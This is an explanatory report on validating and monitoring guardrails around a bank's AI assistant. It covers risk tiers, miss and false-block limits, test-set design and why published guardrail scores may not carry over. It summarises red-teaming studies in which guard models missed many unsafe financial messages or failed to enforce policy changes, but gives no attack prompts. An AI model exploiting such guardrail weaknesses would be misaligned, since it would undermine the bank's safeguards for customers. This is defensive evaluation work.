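# Model risk assessment and continuous validation of AI guardrails in enterprise deployment

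## What are guardrails and model risk?

A guardrail is a check that sits outside a generative AI model and allows, blocks, edits or escalates the model's inputs, its outputs, or the system's next action. Companies put guardrails around chatbots and other assistants that run on large language models because these models respond to almost any input, and nobody can list in advance everything they might write. Model risk, an older idea from banking, is the possibility of harm from a model that is wrong or that people use wrongly. Both ideas apply when an organisation decides whether an AI system and its guardrails are good enough to release and, later, whether they are still good enough to keep running.

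Guardrails are now an ordinary commercial product. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that act while a model is running, compares what the large suppliers offer. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a configurable guardrail layer. OpenAI offers a free classifier that developers can call before or after the main model. Google lets customers set a blocking threshold for each of four kinds of harm, and Anthropic enforces its filters on its own servers, where customers can't see them.

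### One message through a bank's assistant

This report uses a hypothetical bank as its example throughout. The bank's mobile app has an assistant that answers questions about accounts and fees and can prepare payments. The assistant runs on a main model that the bank rents from an outside supplier. It receives one million messages a day, of which the bank should block 1,000, such as attempts to get another customer's details or requests for help with fraud.

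A customer writes, "What does it cost to send money to Canada, and can you send 200 dollars to my sister there?" An input check lets the message through. If the customer had asked for a neighbour's balance, the check would have returned a fixed reply without passing the question to the main model. The system next searches the bank's own documents for passages about foreign transfers and attaches them to the message. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to make the model answer from the bank's fee schedule instead of from what it learned in training. The main model then drafts an answer and proposes a payment.

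An output check examines the draft before the customer sees it. It might compare the stated fee with the retrieved passages, or mask an account number that should not be there. The payment needs a separate permission check, in which ordinary banking software confirms that the customer has the funds and is within the daily limit, and asks the customer to approve the transfer. Finally, the system logs the message, the passages, the answer, each guardrail's decision and the guardrail configuration. The configuration is the exact version of the guardrails in force, including the classifier, policy text, thresholds, rules and what happens when a check fails.

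Ryt Bank, a licensed bank in Malaysia, already runs something close to this. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes its fixed sequence of guardrail, intent classifier, action and confirmation, which at the time served more than 50,000 users and handled about 80,000 transactions a month. Before a transfer goes ahead, the bank's back-end systems check the balance, the transaction limits and the money-laundering rules, and the customer must approve, decline or edit it. The bank found hallucinations, statements with no basis in fact or in the documents, in fewer than 1.5% of cases in its production logs. Most occurred in the part of the system that answers general questions, which has no confirmation step, so a wrong answer there goes straight to the customer.

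Ryt Bank's assistant discards the customer's prompts and the model's inferences and decisions when a session ends, to limit what a data breach could expose. That is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves the bank with fewer records for checking what its guardrail let through.

### The main kinds of guardrail

The simplest guardrail is a pattern rule, which is either a list of forbidden words or a template for the shape of a string, such as sixteen digits in a row. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists both among its filters. A rule takes little compute, gives the same decision every time, and is easy to read. But because it matches characters regardless of meaning, it misses misspelled words, and a rule meant to catch card numbers will also block a sixteen-digit parcel reference.

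A trained classifier is a model, usually a small one, that learns from examples people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It scores each new text, and the operator chooses the score at which the system blocks. Classifiers are fast and can be very accurate. Their weakness, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, is that they never receive the policy itself. They have to infer it from thousands of labelled examples and must be retrained when it changes. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem at Uber, where engineers compared designs for the company's own assistants. A classifier trained on examples from particular assistants did well on those but worse on new ones, or when an assistant's permitted scope changed.

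The alternative is to give a language model both the written policy and the text to classify. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, and so does the guardrail Uber deployed. The bank's compliance team can change a rule by editing a paragraph. OpenAI concedes that the method is slow and expensive, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat it.

A less obvious problem is that the model may not be applying the policy it is given. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this in two ways. The first test shuffled the order of the rules, which doesn't change what they forbid. The accuracy of DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to apply user-written policies, fell by 7.4 percentage points. The second test took texts that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard switched to "safe" in 36% of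 cases. A smaller general-purpose model did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned step by step first. A compliance officer who deletes a rule therefore cannot assume that the guardrail has stopped enforcing it. Explanations are also unreliable. The larger version of *AdaGuard* (2026), a more recent guard model of the same type, named the complete set of broken rules in only 77% of examples.

How well a guardrail works also depends on what its policy lists. In Uber's tests, a guardrail that had only a general description of the assistant caught 57.3% of requests outside the assistant's job. With a list of permitted requests, which the engineers revised once after studying the guardrail's errors, it caught 93.5%. With only a list of forbidden requests, it caught 14.5%, because such a list does not describe what the assistant is for. These figures probably overstate the benefit of listing permitted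 requests, because Pal and colleagues labelled their test messages from the same list they gave the guardrail. Even so, the gap is wide enough to make it believable that listing permitted requests works better.

Source checks compare an answer with the retrieved passages and flag anything the passages do not support. Systems that use retrieval still need these checks. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested several commercial systems on 3,000 questions each. Excluding questions designed to expose gaps in the documents, two of the systems gave only 64 and 70 wrong answers, but 98% of the first system's wrong answers and all of the second's came with sources that did not settle the question.

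The checkers also make mistakes. Some rely on surface wording and, according to *Grounding Probes* (2026), can miss a fluent paraphrase that the source doesn't support. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the first-stage detector missed 203 answers that human readers had marked as hallucinated. A second-stage verifier caught 86% of unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. No check of this kind helps when the source itself is wrong, as when an answer matches last year's fee schedule.

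Tool limits govern what the assistant does, while the other guardrails govern what it reads or writes. The bank decides which operations the assistant may call, up to what amount, and which of them need the customer's approval. These limits are usually fixed code, and no wording in a message can change a limit that the payment system enforces. But Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) stress in *guardscope* that a control can check only the actions that pass through the point where it sits. A payment may also satisfy every limit and still go to the wrong person, in which case preventing the error depends on the customer reading the confirmation screen.

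A guardrail is different from a refusal by the main model. Suppliers train their models to decline certain requests, and OpenAI describes that training and its external classifiers as separate layers of defence. A trained refusal is one of the outputs the model may produce, so the bank cannot set a threshold for it or test it apart from the rest of the model, and it may change whenever the supplier updates the model. A guardrail that the bank runs has its own settings, version number and log entry. The distinction is less clear when the main model checks its own output in a second pass, which *Beyond Training* counts as a filter. The check is a separate step, but the same model may make the same mistake twice.

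### Where model risk comes from

Banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan, what a security is worth and how much capital to hold. In April 2011, two US supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), set out what they expected of these banks in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The guidance defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs". US regulators replaced it in April 2026 with guidance that does not cover generative AI, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states, but writers on AI still start from the older definition. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), for example, applies it to AI agents,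 on the grounds that the institution that deploys a model bears the consequences of its errors.

The definition covers both errors in a model and misuse of a sound one. A model is in error when a mistake in its design, data or code makes its outputs inaccurate for their intended purpose. Misuse can be deliberate, as when a bank applies a credit model to a new product, or it can arise because the bank's customers change while the model stays the same. The hypothetical assistant can fail in both ways. If it misstates the transfer fee, the model is wrong. If branch staff paste its answers into letters about mortgage arrears, a task nobody designed or tested it for, the bank has a misuse problem even when each answer is accurate in itself.

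The guidance has two main remedies, validation and monitoring. Validation means using evidence to check that a model is fit for its stated use, with some independence from the people who built it. It covers bought models as well as those built in-house. Monitoring means continuing to check the model after it goes into use, because products, customers and markets change.

### Why a generative system strains the idea

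All this assumes a model that outputs a number. If a credit model forecasts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default, the bank can check the forecast later by counting the defaults. The assistant writes text instead. It can explain a transfer fee well or badly in many ways, and no later event shows whether the customer got a good explanation, so somebody has to read the answer and judge it.

Under the 2011 guidance, development should also begin with a clear statement of purpose. A text box accepts any question, so an assistant's purpose is hard to define and harder to enforce. Customers will ask the bank's assistant about tax, divorce and the weather, so its normal traffic will include what counts as misuse under the guidance.

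A validator who gives a conventional model the same input twice expects the same output, but a language model may give two different answers. Language models usually pick each word partly at random. Developers can turn the randomness off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely next word, but the answers can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different completions from 1,000 identical requests to one large model at temperature zero. The main cause was that servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic, which can change the model's choice when two words are almost equally likely.

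Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, looked for the same effect in financial tasks. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical outputs in every run, while a model with 120 billion parameters did so in 12.5% of runs. That figure is imprecise because there were only 16 runs per condition (the 95% interval runs from 3.5% to 36%). The test also counted any change of wording as a difference, so it measures variation, not error. Such variation is still awkward for a bank that has to show an examiner how it arrived at an answer several months ago.

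The last difficulty is that the bank does not control the main model. The supplier chose the training data and decides when to change the model. Ryt Bank built its own model largely for this reason. Chua and colleagues present building in-house as a regulatory requirement, citing the unclear origin of outside models' training data and update schedules that do not fit a bank's obligations. Most organisations will not build their own model, so they must validate one that they can test only from the outside.

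### The guardrail is often a model too

Guardrails partly remedy model risk, but the ones above, apart from pattern rules and fixed limits, are themselves models. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes filtering by "confidence classification", meaning a score and a cut-off. A classifier of this kind fits the 2011 definition better than the assistant it protects, because it turns data into a number and people can compare its decision with a right answer.

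A guardrail therefore carries both kinds of model risk too. It may be wrong, as DynaGuard was when a rule disappeared. It may also be misused, for instance if the bank screens Portuguese voice transcripts with a filter that its supplier tuned on English chat.

The 2011 guidance also warns that when models share assumptions, data or methods, one flaw can affect several of them at once. This risk applies to guardrails. Uber uses one language model to check both inputs and outputs. At Ryt Bank, the guardrail, the intent classifier and the agents that act on requests are all versions of one model, each with a small task-specific addition. There are good engineering reasons to share a model, but two checks that do so offer less protection than two independent ones, and multiplying their miss rates would overstate how safe the bank is.

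### The four outcomes of a decision

Whatever its type, a guardrail that decides whether to block a message can be right in two ways and wrong in two.

| | The bank should block the message | The message is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Guardrail blocks it** | Correct block: a request for a neighbour's balance gets a fixed reply | False block (false positive): a customer reporting a fraud gets turned away |
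| **Guardrail allows it** | Miss (false negative): the request for the neighbour's balance reaches the main model | Correct pass: the question about transfer fees gets an answer |

The miss rate is the share of content the bank should block that gets through, and the false-block rate is the share of legitimate content that gets blocked. A guard can bring the miss rate to zero by blocking everything, or the false-block rate to zero by passing everything, but it is hard to bring both to zero at once. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) calls a guard "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output and "permissive" if it passes every permitted one.

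Uber faced this choice when it compared guardrail models. The smallest model it tried allowed 11% of a set of general attack messages, but it approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate messages, depending on the sample. The model Uber deployed allowed 15% of the attacks and approved 99% to 100% of the legitimate messages. Uber accepted the additional missed attacks because the smallest model would have blocked a third or more of legitimate messages.

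The bank validates a guardrail by giving it messages whose right answers are already known and counting how many fall in each cell of the table. Monitoring is harder because the right answers for live messages aren't known. The bank may learn of a false block from a customer's complaint, but a miss usually leaves only a log entry marked "allowed", which looks like the entries for the 999,000 legitimate messages that arrived the same day.

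## How much protection does a given use of AI need?

No guardrail eliminates both misses and false blocks, so an organisation has to decide how many of each it can tolerate in a given use. A clumsy sentence in an internal memo wastes a few minutes of someone's time, while a payment to the wrong person can cost a customer a month's rent. The organisation uses a risk assessment to work out, before release, how strict the guardrails must be. NIST, the US standards agency, takes this approach in its AI Risk Management Framework, in which an organisation's own risk tolerance determines how much risk management a system needs.

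### Describing the system and its purpose

The hypothetical bank starts by adding the assistant to its inventory of the AI systems it runs. The entry lists the main model and its supplier, the guardrail configuration, the data the assistant can read and the operations it can call. It also names an owner, a manager who answers for the assistant and can switch it off. The bank chooses the head of mobile banking over the engineer who maintains the classifier, because only the head can decide that the assistant should stop handling payments.

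Large firms find it hard to keep lists of their AI uses. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms in Asia, told Singapore's regulator that a full record of every AI feature could create an "immense operational burden". It proposed full entries for higher-risk uses and short ones for the rest. A bank can't know which uses are risky until it has some facts about them, but a few lines on each use's purpose, data, permitted actions and owner are probably enough to sort them by risk.

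The owner then writes down what the assistant may and may not do. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what such a record may contain, including who can call the system, what actions it could take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. The bank's assistant may explain fees, find past transactions and prepare payments of up to $500 a day. It may not give investment advice, reveal anything about another customer or change a customer's phone number. It must pass reports of fraud to an employee. This record can also serve as the guardrail's policy text, and Uber's tests suggest that the list of permitted requests will be the most useful part.

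### Listing failures and judging them

Next the bank lists what could go wrong and who would be harmed. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for public bodies, recommends that engineers, lawyers, security staff, business experts and users do this together and include even unlikely scenarios. It provides questions in nine categories, from financial loss to whether people can contest a decision and get redress. The last category matters because the person harmed may never have used the system. For example, if the system reveals a customer's balance to a neighbour, the customer was not in the conversation and may not find out.

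For each failure, the bank judges how bad one occurrence would be (severity), whether the bank can undo it (reversibility), how many people it could reach before someone notices (exposure), and how far the system can go before a person can stop it (autonomy).

| Failure | Who suffers | Severity | Reversible? | Exposure | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant states last year's transfer fee | Customers who ask about fees | Low | Yes, with refunds | Thousands of people | A source check, but only if the source is current |
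| It reveals a neighbour's balance | The neighbour | High | No | Usually one person | Input and output checks |
| It prepares a payment to the wrong person | The customer | High | Only if the money comes back | One payment | The customer, on the confirmation screen |
| A guardrail blocks a report of fraud in progress | The customer | High | Often not | One person | The customer, by phoning instead |

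One outdated document can produce the same wrong fee in every conversation, so the failure that looks least serious in the table can still be expensive. If it costs 20,000 customers five dollars each, the total is $100,000. The table includes the blocked fraud report because guardrails can also cause harm.

### Consequence or sophistication?

The bank now assigns a risk tier, which sets how strictly it tests the assistant and who must approve the release. The OCC suggests how to choose the tier in *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework* (2026), a non-binding guide for its bank examiners that uses "super intelligence" as a new official name for AI. Under this guide, a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could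 present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft text.

Suppose the simple agent tops up a current account from savings whenever the balance falls below $100. Its rules are easy to read, but if one is wrong, the agent could move money in 50,000 accounts overnight before an employee checks. The drafting model is much harder to understand and may make more mistakes, but an employee has a chance to catch each one before it reaches a customer. A bank that sorted systems by sophistication would spend most of its testing effort on the drafting model.

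The lower tier is right for the drafting model only as long as employees read the drafts before sending them. If employees start sending drafts unread, the model is in effect writing to customers, and the bank has to reassess it even though the software hasn't changed.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, gave technology more weight in the draft guidelines it published in 2025. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the draft told firms to consider at least impact, complexity and reliance. Waystone's *Consultation* explains that impact means effects on customers, operations and compliance. Complexity covers opaque models and data problems, and reliance covers the use of AI for critical decisions and customer outcomes.

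Most of ASIFMA's members objected to complexity as a main factor. They argued that a simple model can do serious harm to clients while a complex internal tool does little. They also complained that the draft treated all AI agents as complex, which makes the factor useless for telling dangerous agents from harmless ones. These firms have an interest in lighter rules, but their argument is good. Complexity doesn't make a leaked balance more harmful, but it does make leaks harder to predict, because testers have to infer an opaque model's behaviour from samples. ASIFMA would keep complexity as a secondary factor, and its most sensible use is to raise the amount of evidence the bank needs within a tier.

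The OCC's framework still takes some account of the technology itself. The factors Morrison Foerster lists from it include explainability and provenance (where the system came from), as well as reversibility, autonomy, customer impact and the breadth of the system's permissions.

The Singapore draft's definition of AI left out tools that follow only predefined rules, so the savings agent would not count as AI however much money it moved. A bank that assigns risk tiers only to what it calls AI needs other software controls to cover such an agent.

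The bank also has to decide whether to assign the tier before or after accounting for the guardrails. The MAS draft required firms to assess both inherent risk, before controls, and residual risk, after them. Inherent risk is the safer basis for a tier. If the bank puts the assistant in a low tier because its guardrails are good, it will test them lightly, and the low tier will depend on guardrails nobody has checked properly. The OCC's use of human oversight as a criterion raises the same problem, since approval by a person is also a control. A bank that lowers the tier for payments because customers confirm them has less reason to find out whether customers read the confirmation screen.

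The bank has three tiers and places the assistant in the highest because of its worst plausible failures. Averaging across all the failures would let several harmless ones dilute a serious one. The bank might save effort by treating fee questions as a separate, lower-risk use, but only if its software keeps them separate from payments. If one text box and one model handle both, a customer can ask about a fee and request a transfer in the same sentence.

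### Choosing guardrails and setting limits

The UK Government toolkit groups responses to a risk into avoiding, limiting, transferring and accepting it. The bank avoids one risk by giving the assistant no way to change a phone number. It limits others with guardrails, such as a classifier that makes failures less frequent and a $500 payment cap that reduces the damage when one happens.

Transferring a risk needs more care. One of the toolkit's suggestions for doing so is to tell users that they rely on the system's output at their own risk. This warning may shift some liability, but customers who act on a wrong fee lose the same amount of money even if they were warned.

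For guardrails that make mistakes, the bank has to turn "high risk" into a number that engineers can design for. The calculation is short:

expected misses per day = messages per day × base rate × miss rate

The base rate is the share of traffic that the bank should block. If the bank receives one million messages a day and the base rate is 0.1%, 1,000 of those messages are violations. If it can tolerate 20 misses a day, the miss rate can be at most 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%. The bank sets the limit of 20 by judging harm, and might base it on the losses it is willing to bear or the number of incidents its staff can investigate.

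That limit treats all violations alike. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 daily violations are severe, such as attempts to get into another person's account, and the bank can tolerate only one severe miss in ten days. That is 0.1 misses a day, so the guardrail can miss at most 0.1 ÷ 50, or 0.2%, of severe violations. A guardrail that missed 2% of both severe and other violations would meet the overall limit but let through one severe violation a day, ten times what the bank can tolerate. The bank therefore needs a separate limit, and separate test messages, for severe violations.

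A tolerance of one severe miss in ten days, on average, allows about 36 a year. If the misses occur independently, about a quarter of all ten-day periods will contain two or more. The people who approve the limit should see these figures first.

These targets are demanding. Uber's guardrail missed 15% of test attacks, and at that rate the bank would let through 150 violations a day. The comparison is rough because Uber's test messages are not the bank's traffic, but it suggests that the bank should not expect a single language-model guardrail to meet the limit. If adding a second, different check still does not meet it, the bank can remove the most dangerous functions or ask its management to accept more misses. Quietly raising the tolerance after seeing the test results would defeat the purpose of setting it.

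False blocks need a limit too. At a rate of 1%, the guardrail would block 9,990 of the bank's 999,000 legitimate messages a day. If the bank can tolerate 1,000 false blocks a day, the limit is about 0.1%.

Some false blocks also need a stricter limit than others. Suppose 500 legitimate messages a day report a fraud in progress, and the bank will tolerate blocking one of them every ten days. The false-block limit for those messages is then 0.02%. This may be hard to meet, because a customer describing a fraud uses many of the same words as someone planning one.

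### Pricing both errors

Limits set what the bank will tolerate, but they don't show whether a stricter threshold is worth its cost. To judge that, the bank can put a price on each error. This example uses invented prices of $50 for an ordinary miss, $20,000 for a severe one and $2 for a false block, to cover extra phone calls and lost goodwill. The table compares a threshold that only just meets the bank's main limits with a stricter one that halves the misses and triples the false blocks.

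| Cost per day | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Severe misses, out of 50 | 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,000 | 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000 |
| Ordinary misses, out of 950 | 19 × $50 = $950 | 9.5 × $50 = $475 |
| False blocks, out of 999,000 | 999 × $2 = $1,998 | 2,997 × $2 = $5,994 |
| Total | $4,948 | $7,469 |

At these prices the looser threshold is cheaper, because the bank handles so many more legitimate messages than violations that a small rise in the false-block rate costs more than a large fall in misses saves. But the bank can't justify a disclosure that the law forbids by showing that prevention costs more, so it should rule out any settings that exceed its legal limits before comparing the costs of the rest.

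### What remains, and who accepts it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the guardrails have acted. A useful statement of it is specific enough to be proved wrong. The bank might write, "Assuming 1,000 messages a day are violations, we expect this guardrail configuration to produce up to 20 misses a day, including one severe miss every ten days, and up to 1,000 false blocks a day." The statement should also give a date or an event, such as a new main model, after which the bank's acceptance of the risk lapses.

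Someone then has to accept that risk. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that MAS's final guidelines make the board and senior management responsible for a clear risk appetite from October 2027. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk a firm is willing to take. During the consultation, ASIFMA had argued that boards should set the appetite and leave day-to-day oversight to committees and senior managers. The hypothetical bank does this: its board sets the limit on severe misses, and the head of mobile banking can accept residual risk within that limit but must go back to the board to exceed it. The engineers supply the estimates but do not sign off on the risk, since they would be approving their own work.

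A bank can accept a risk that its customers never agreed to. The neighbour whose balance leaks had no part in deciding that one severe miss in ten days was tolerable. This is a reason to set stricter limits on harm to outsiders than on losses the bank bears itself.

Risks accepted separately can also add up to more than anyone intended. If a bank accepts one severe miss every ten days from each of five assistants, it should expect one every two days overall. The MAS draft called for firms to review their combined AI risk periodically. The OCC framework does not imply any requirement to aggregate it, but a bank may still do so.

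### When the numbers are guesses

The inputs to the arithmetic above are uncertain. The bank has no traffic in which to count violations before release, and afterwards it can count only the ones that somebody finds. The UK Government toolkit says that AI projects lack the historical data needed to estimate likelihood, and suggests combining whatever records exist with model tests, expert judgement and trials.

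The toolkit nevertheless turns these estimates into a single score. A team rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Likelihood 1 means a probability below 5%, and likelihood 5 means one above 80%. On the financial scale, impact 1 is a loss below £10,000 and impact 5 is a loss above £1 million. A 4% chance of losing £2 million and a 90% chance of losing £5,000 both score 5, although the expected losses are £80,000 and £4,500.

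The scores can even put risks in the wrong order. A loss of £10,000 to £50,000 with a probability between 50% and 80% scores 8, but its expected cost is at most £40,000, half the expected cost of the £2 million risk that scores 5. The numbers from 1 to 5 are ranks, so their product does not measure the amount of harm.

The likelihood scale also works poorly for a high-volume system. Its bands give no time period, and at a million messages a day, a one-in-a-million failure is almost certain to happen within a month, so nearly every failure the bank could list would score 5 for likelihood. The expected number of failures per day is a better measure because it distinguishes a daily problem from a monthly one.

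Critics of numerical scoring can argue that a score looks more objective than it is. A team that wants a lower tier can change an impact score from 4 to 3, and there is too little data to prove the change wrong. On this view, a plain description of the worst failure would be more honest.

Descriptions of risk can be too vague to set a threshold, though. In the toolkit's scale of risk appetite, a "cautious" department accepts "limited" security risks. An engineer given that description still has to choose a threshold, and nobody else will know how much harm it allows. Written assumptions at least let a reviewer see where the figure came from and change it when better evidence arrives.

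Giving an estimate as a range shows how uncertain it is, and sometimes shows that the uncertainty does not affect the decision. In the comparison of thresholds, the $20,000 cost of a severe miss was a guess, but the stricter threshold becomes cheaper only if that cost exceeds about $70,000. If every plausible estimate lies between $5,000 and $40,000, the bank does not need an exact figure, because the looser threshold costs less across that range, provided the other cost estimates are about right.

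In other cases the range is too wide to settle the decision. Suppose the bank believes that there are between 10 and 250 severe violations a day. To keep to one severe miss in ten days, the guardrail could miss 1% of them if there are 10 a day, but only 0.04% if there are 250. The bank could not justify any single target within that range, and a guardrail built for the middle could be far too weak.

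The bank can reduce its exposure by first releasing the assistant to 1% of its customers. If they resemble the rest, even the highest estimate implies only 2.5 severe attempts a day, and a guardrail that missed 4% of them would stay within the limit. Reviewers can meanwhile read a sample of the messages to narrow the range of estimates before the bank opens the assistant to everyone.

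## How is a guardrail tested before release?

Before the bank opens the assistant to even 1% of its customers, it needs evidence that the guardrails can come close to meeting the limits on misses and false blocks. Most of that evidence comes from a test set, a collection of messages that people have already labelled with the right answers. Running the test may take minutes, but writing and labelling the messages can take weeks, and any mistake in the messages or labels distorts the results.

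### Writing the test messages

The bank starts from its written policy. For each rule, it collects messages that clearly break the rule, messages that clearly don't, and borderline cases.

| Rule | Clear violation | Clear non-violation | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing about another customer | "What is my neighbour's balance?" | "What is my balance?" | "Has my sister received the money I sent?" |
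| Give no investment advice | "Should I put my savings into shares?" | "What interest does the savings account pay?" | "Is your savings account better than a bond?" |
| Do not help with fraud | A request for a fake payment receipt | "Someone is emptying my account" | "What do fake texts from the bank look like?" |

The borderline column takes the longest to fill because it exposes gaps in the policy. The compliance team has to decide whether a payment's arrival counts as information about the sister. If nobody decides, the answer will depend on where the classifier's threshold happens to be set.

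Clear test cases are most useful in pairs that differ in one detail. For example, a customer might ask for their own balance in one case and for someone else's in the other. A guardrail that blocks both questions is reacting to the word "balance" and has not learned whose balance the customer may see.

A guardrail that applies a written policy also needs the rule-deletion test that DynaGuard usually failed. The test set in *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) includes bans on financial and tax advice. Such bans can contradict what a guard model learned in training, where questions about shares probably counted as safe. The bank's own ban on investment advice is therefore a good rule to use in this test.

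The test set also needs ordinary traffic, since messages written to illustrate rules are tidier than those customers send. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that was already in production, so its engineers could build a test set for each of six new threats from real messages. They added harmless messages where the traffic contained too few. A bank with a new assistant has no such traffic, but it can use questions from its call centre and website search box after removing personal details, although people phrase things differently on the phone.

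IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, suggests generating synthetic test messages from a small set of real ones. It recommends varying the topic, the severity of the harm, the phrasing and the kind of user, from novices to people with bad intentions. It also suggests using at least 30 to 50 messages for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. That many messages are enough to reveal a rule that the guardrail doesn't enforce at all, but far too few to confirm a miss rate of 0.2%.

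A guardrail needs separate test messages for each language its customers write in. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at Global AI Action Summit* describes a joint project by Singapore and Japan on whether guardrails work in languages other than English. Translating the English test set is a start, but it misses local slang, local frauds and switching between languages mid-sentence, so native speakers should write some of the messages from scratch.

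Long conversations are harder to test because some messages break a rule only in the context of earlier ones. "And what about hers?" is harmless after a question about a branch manager's opening hours, but not after a question about an account balance. Each test item must therefore include the whole conversation up to that point. *HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on 496 conversations, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that read only the last message scored 0.66, while one that tracked how the conversation changed scored 0.73. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the advantage isn't established, but both scores are low enough to show that success on single messages is little evidence of success on long conversations.

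### Labelling them

The bank then has at least two people separately label each message with the right answer. They don't see the guardrail's verdict, because seeing it tends to sway their judgment.

Their rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two people each mark 10% of messages as violations. If they did so at random, they would still agree on 82% of messages, mostly by both choosing "legitimate". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

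kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agree on 91% of messages, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which is halfway between chance-level and perfect agreement.

The bank can settle disputes between labellers by majority vote or by sending them to an expert. A vote is quick, but two labellers who have misunderstood a rule will outvote a third who understands it. An expert's decision is slower but comes with a reason, which the bank can add to the policy. If labellers keep disagreeing about the same rule, the rule is probably unclear, and rewriting it will help more than hiring another labeller.

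Labelling errors also limit how small an error rate the bank can measure. Suppose 1% of the messages labelled as severe violations are harmless. A perfect guardrail would allow them, and the test would show a 1% miss rate, five times the bank's limit for severe violations. When error rates are this low, someone should reread every apparent miss before the bank concludes that a guardrail has failed.

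Finally, the bank divides the test set in two. Engineers use one part to choose thresholds and rewrite the policy text, while the validators withhold the other until the configuration is final. Reworded copies of the same message must go in the same part, or the engineers will in effect have seen some of the withheld messages. Once the engineers have studied and fixed the guardrail's errors on the withheld part, the validators need new messages for the next test.

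### Why public scores may not carry over

The bank can't substitute the supplier's published scores for this work because public benchmarks test a different policy on different messages. A guardrail can score well on hate speech and violence but fail to recognize investment advice.

Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, measured this gap at Bloomberg, the financial data company. They first listed risks for investment firms and their technology suppliers, including partial financial advice, leaks of confidential information and market abuse. In four sessions, people with backgrounds in security, engineering and finance then tried to get unsafe answers from several financial question-answering systems. The sessions produced 10,400 user messages, 5,898 of them unsafe, and 7,340 answers, 772 of them unsafe. At least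 three trained people labelled each item and the majority decided the label, although two experts labelled 2,337 of the examples using the list of risks without detailed instructions.

The researchers ran four openly available guardrails on this material, first with their default policies and then with prompts expanded to describe the financial risks. They also wrote 649 ordinary business queries that no guardrail should block.

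| Guardrail | Policy | Unsafe messages missed | Unsafe answers missed | Ordinary queries blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Default | 93% | 99% | 0.0% |
| | Expanded | 98% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Default | 78% | 88% | 0.2% |
| | Expanded | 77% | 87% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | Default | 83% | 89% | 0.5% |
| | Expanded | 78% | 88% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | Default | 90% | 98% | 0.0% |
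| | Expanded | 65% | 75% | 32.8% |

Giving the guardrails a description of the financial risks barely helped three of them. It did help ShieldGemma, which went from catching almost none of the requests for financial advice and similar help to catching 73%, but it then blocked a third of ordinary queries. In the default setting, the guardrails had near-zero false-block rates because they blocked little of anything. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports no false blocks by Microsoft's Azure Content Safety on tests based on the rules of FINRA, which oversees US brokers, but that figure also means little without the miss rate.

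Gehrmann and colleagues also tested the guardrails on a category they should cover even though they weren't designed for finance, which includes violence, weapons and self-harm. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a guardrail misses harmful messages or blocks harmless ones. The makers of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and AEGIS reported scores of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.76 on their own tests, but the same models scored 0.34, 0.55 and 0.58 on Bloomberg's messages. Differences in how each maker defines the category may explain some of the drop, though the researchers judged that they explained little of it. Newer guardrails may do better, but a bank would have to test them on banking messages to find out.

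### Published and unseen prompts

A guardrail may also have been trained on the benchmark or on similar text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, gave the right verdict on 91.0% of the public prompts but 33.8% of the new ones. According to Young, every model did worse on the new prompts, and high benchmark scores may reflect training on the benchmarks.

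The comparison is flawed because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A model that allows nearly everything therefore scores far better on the public prompts, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both groups. Young reports enough detail to recalculate the scores for harmful prompts alone, but the results are ranges because Young does not report each model's verdicts on the ten harmless new prompts.

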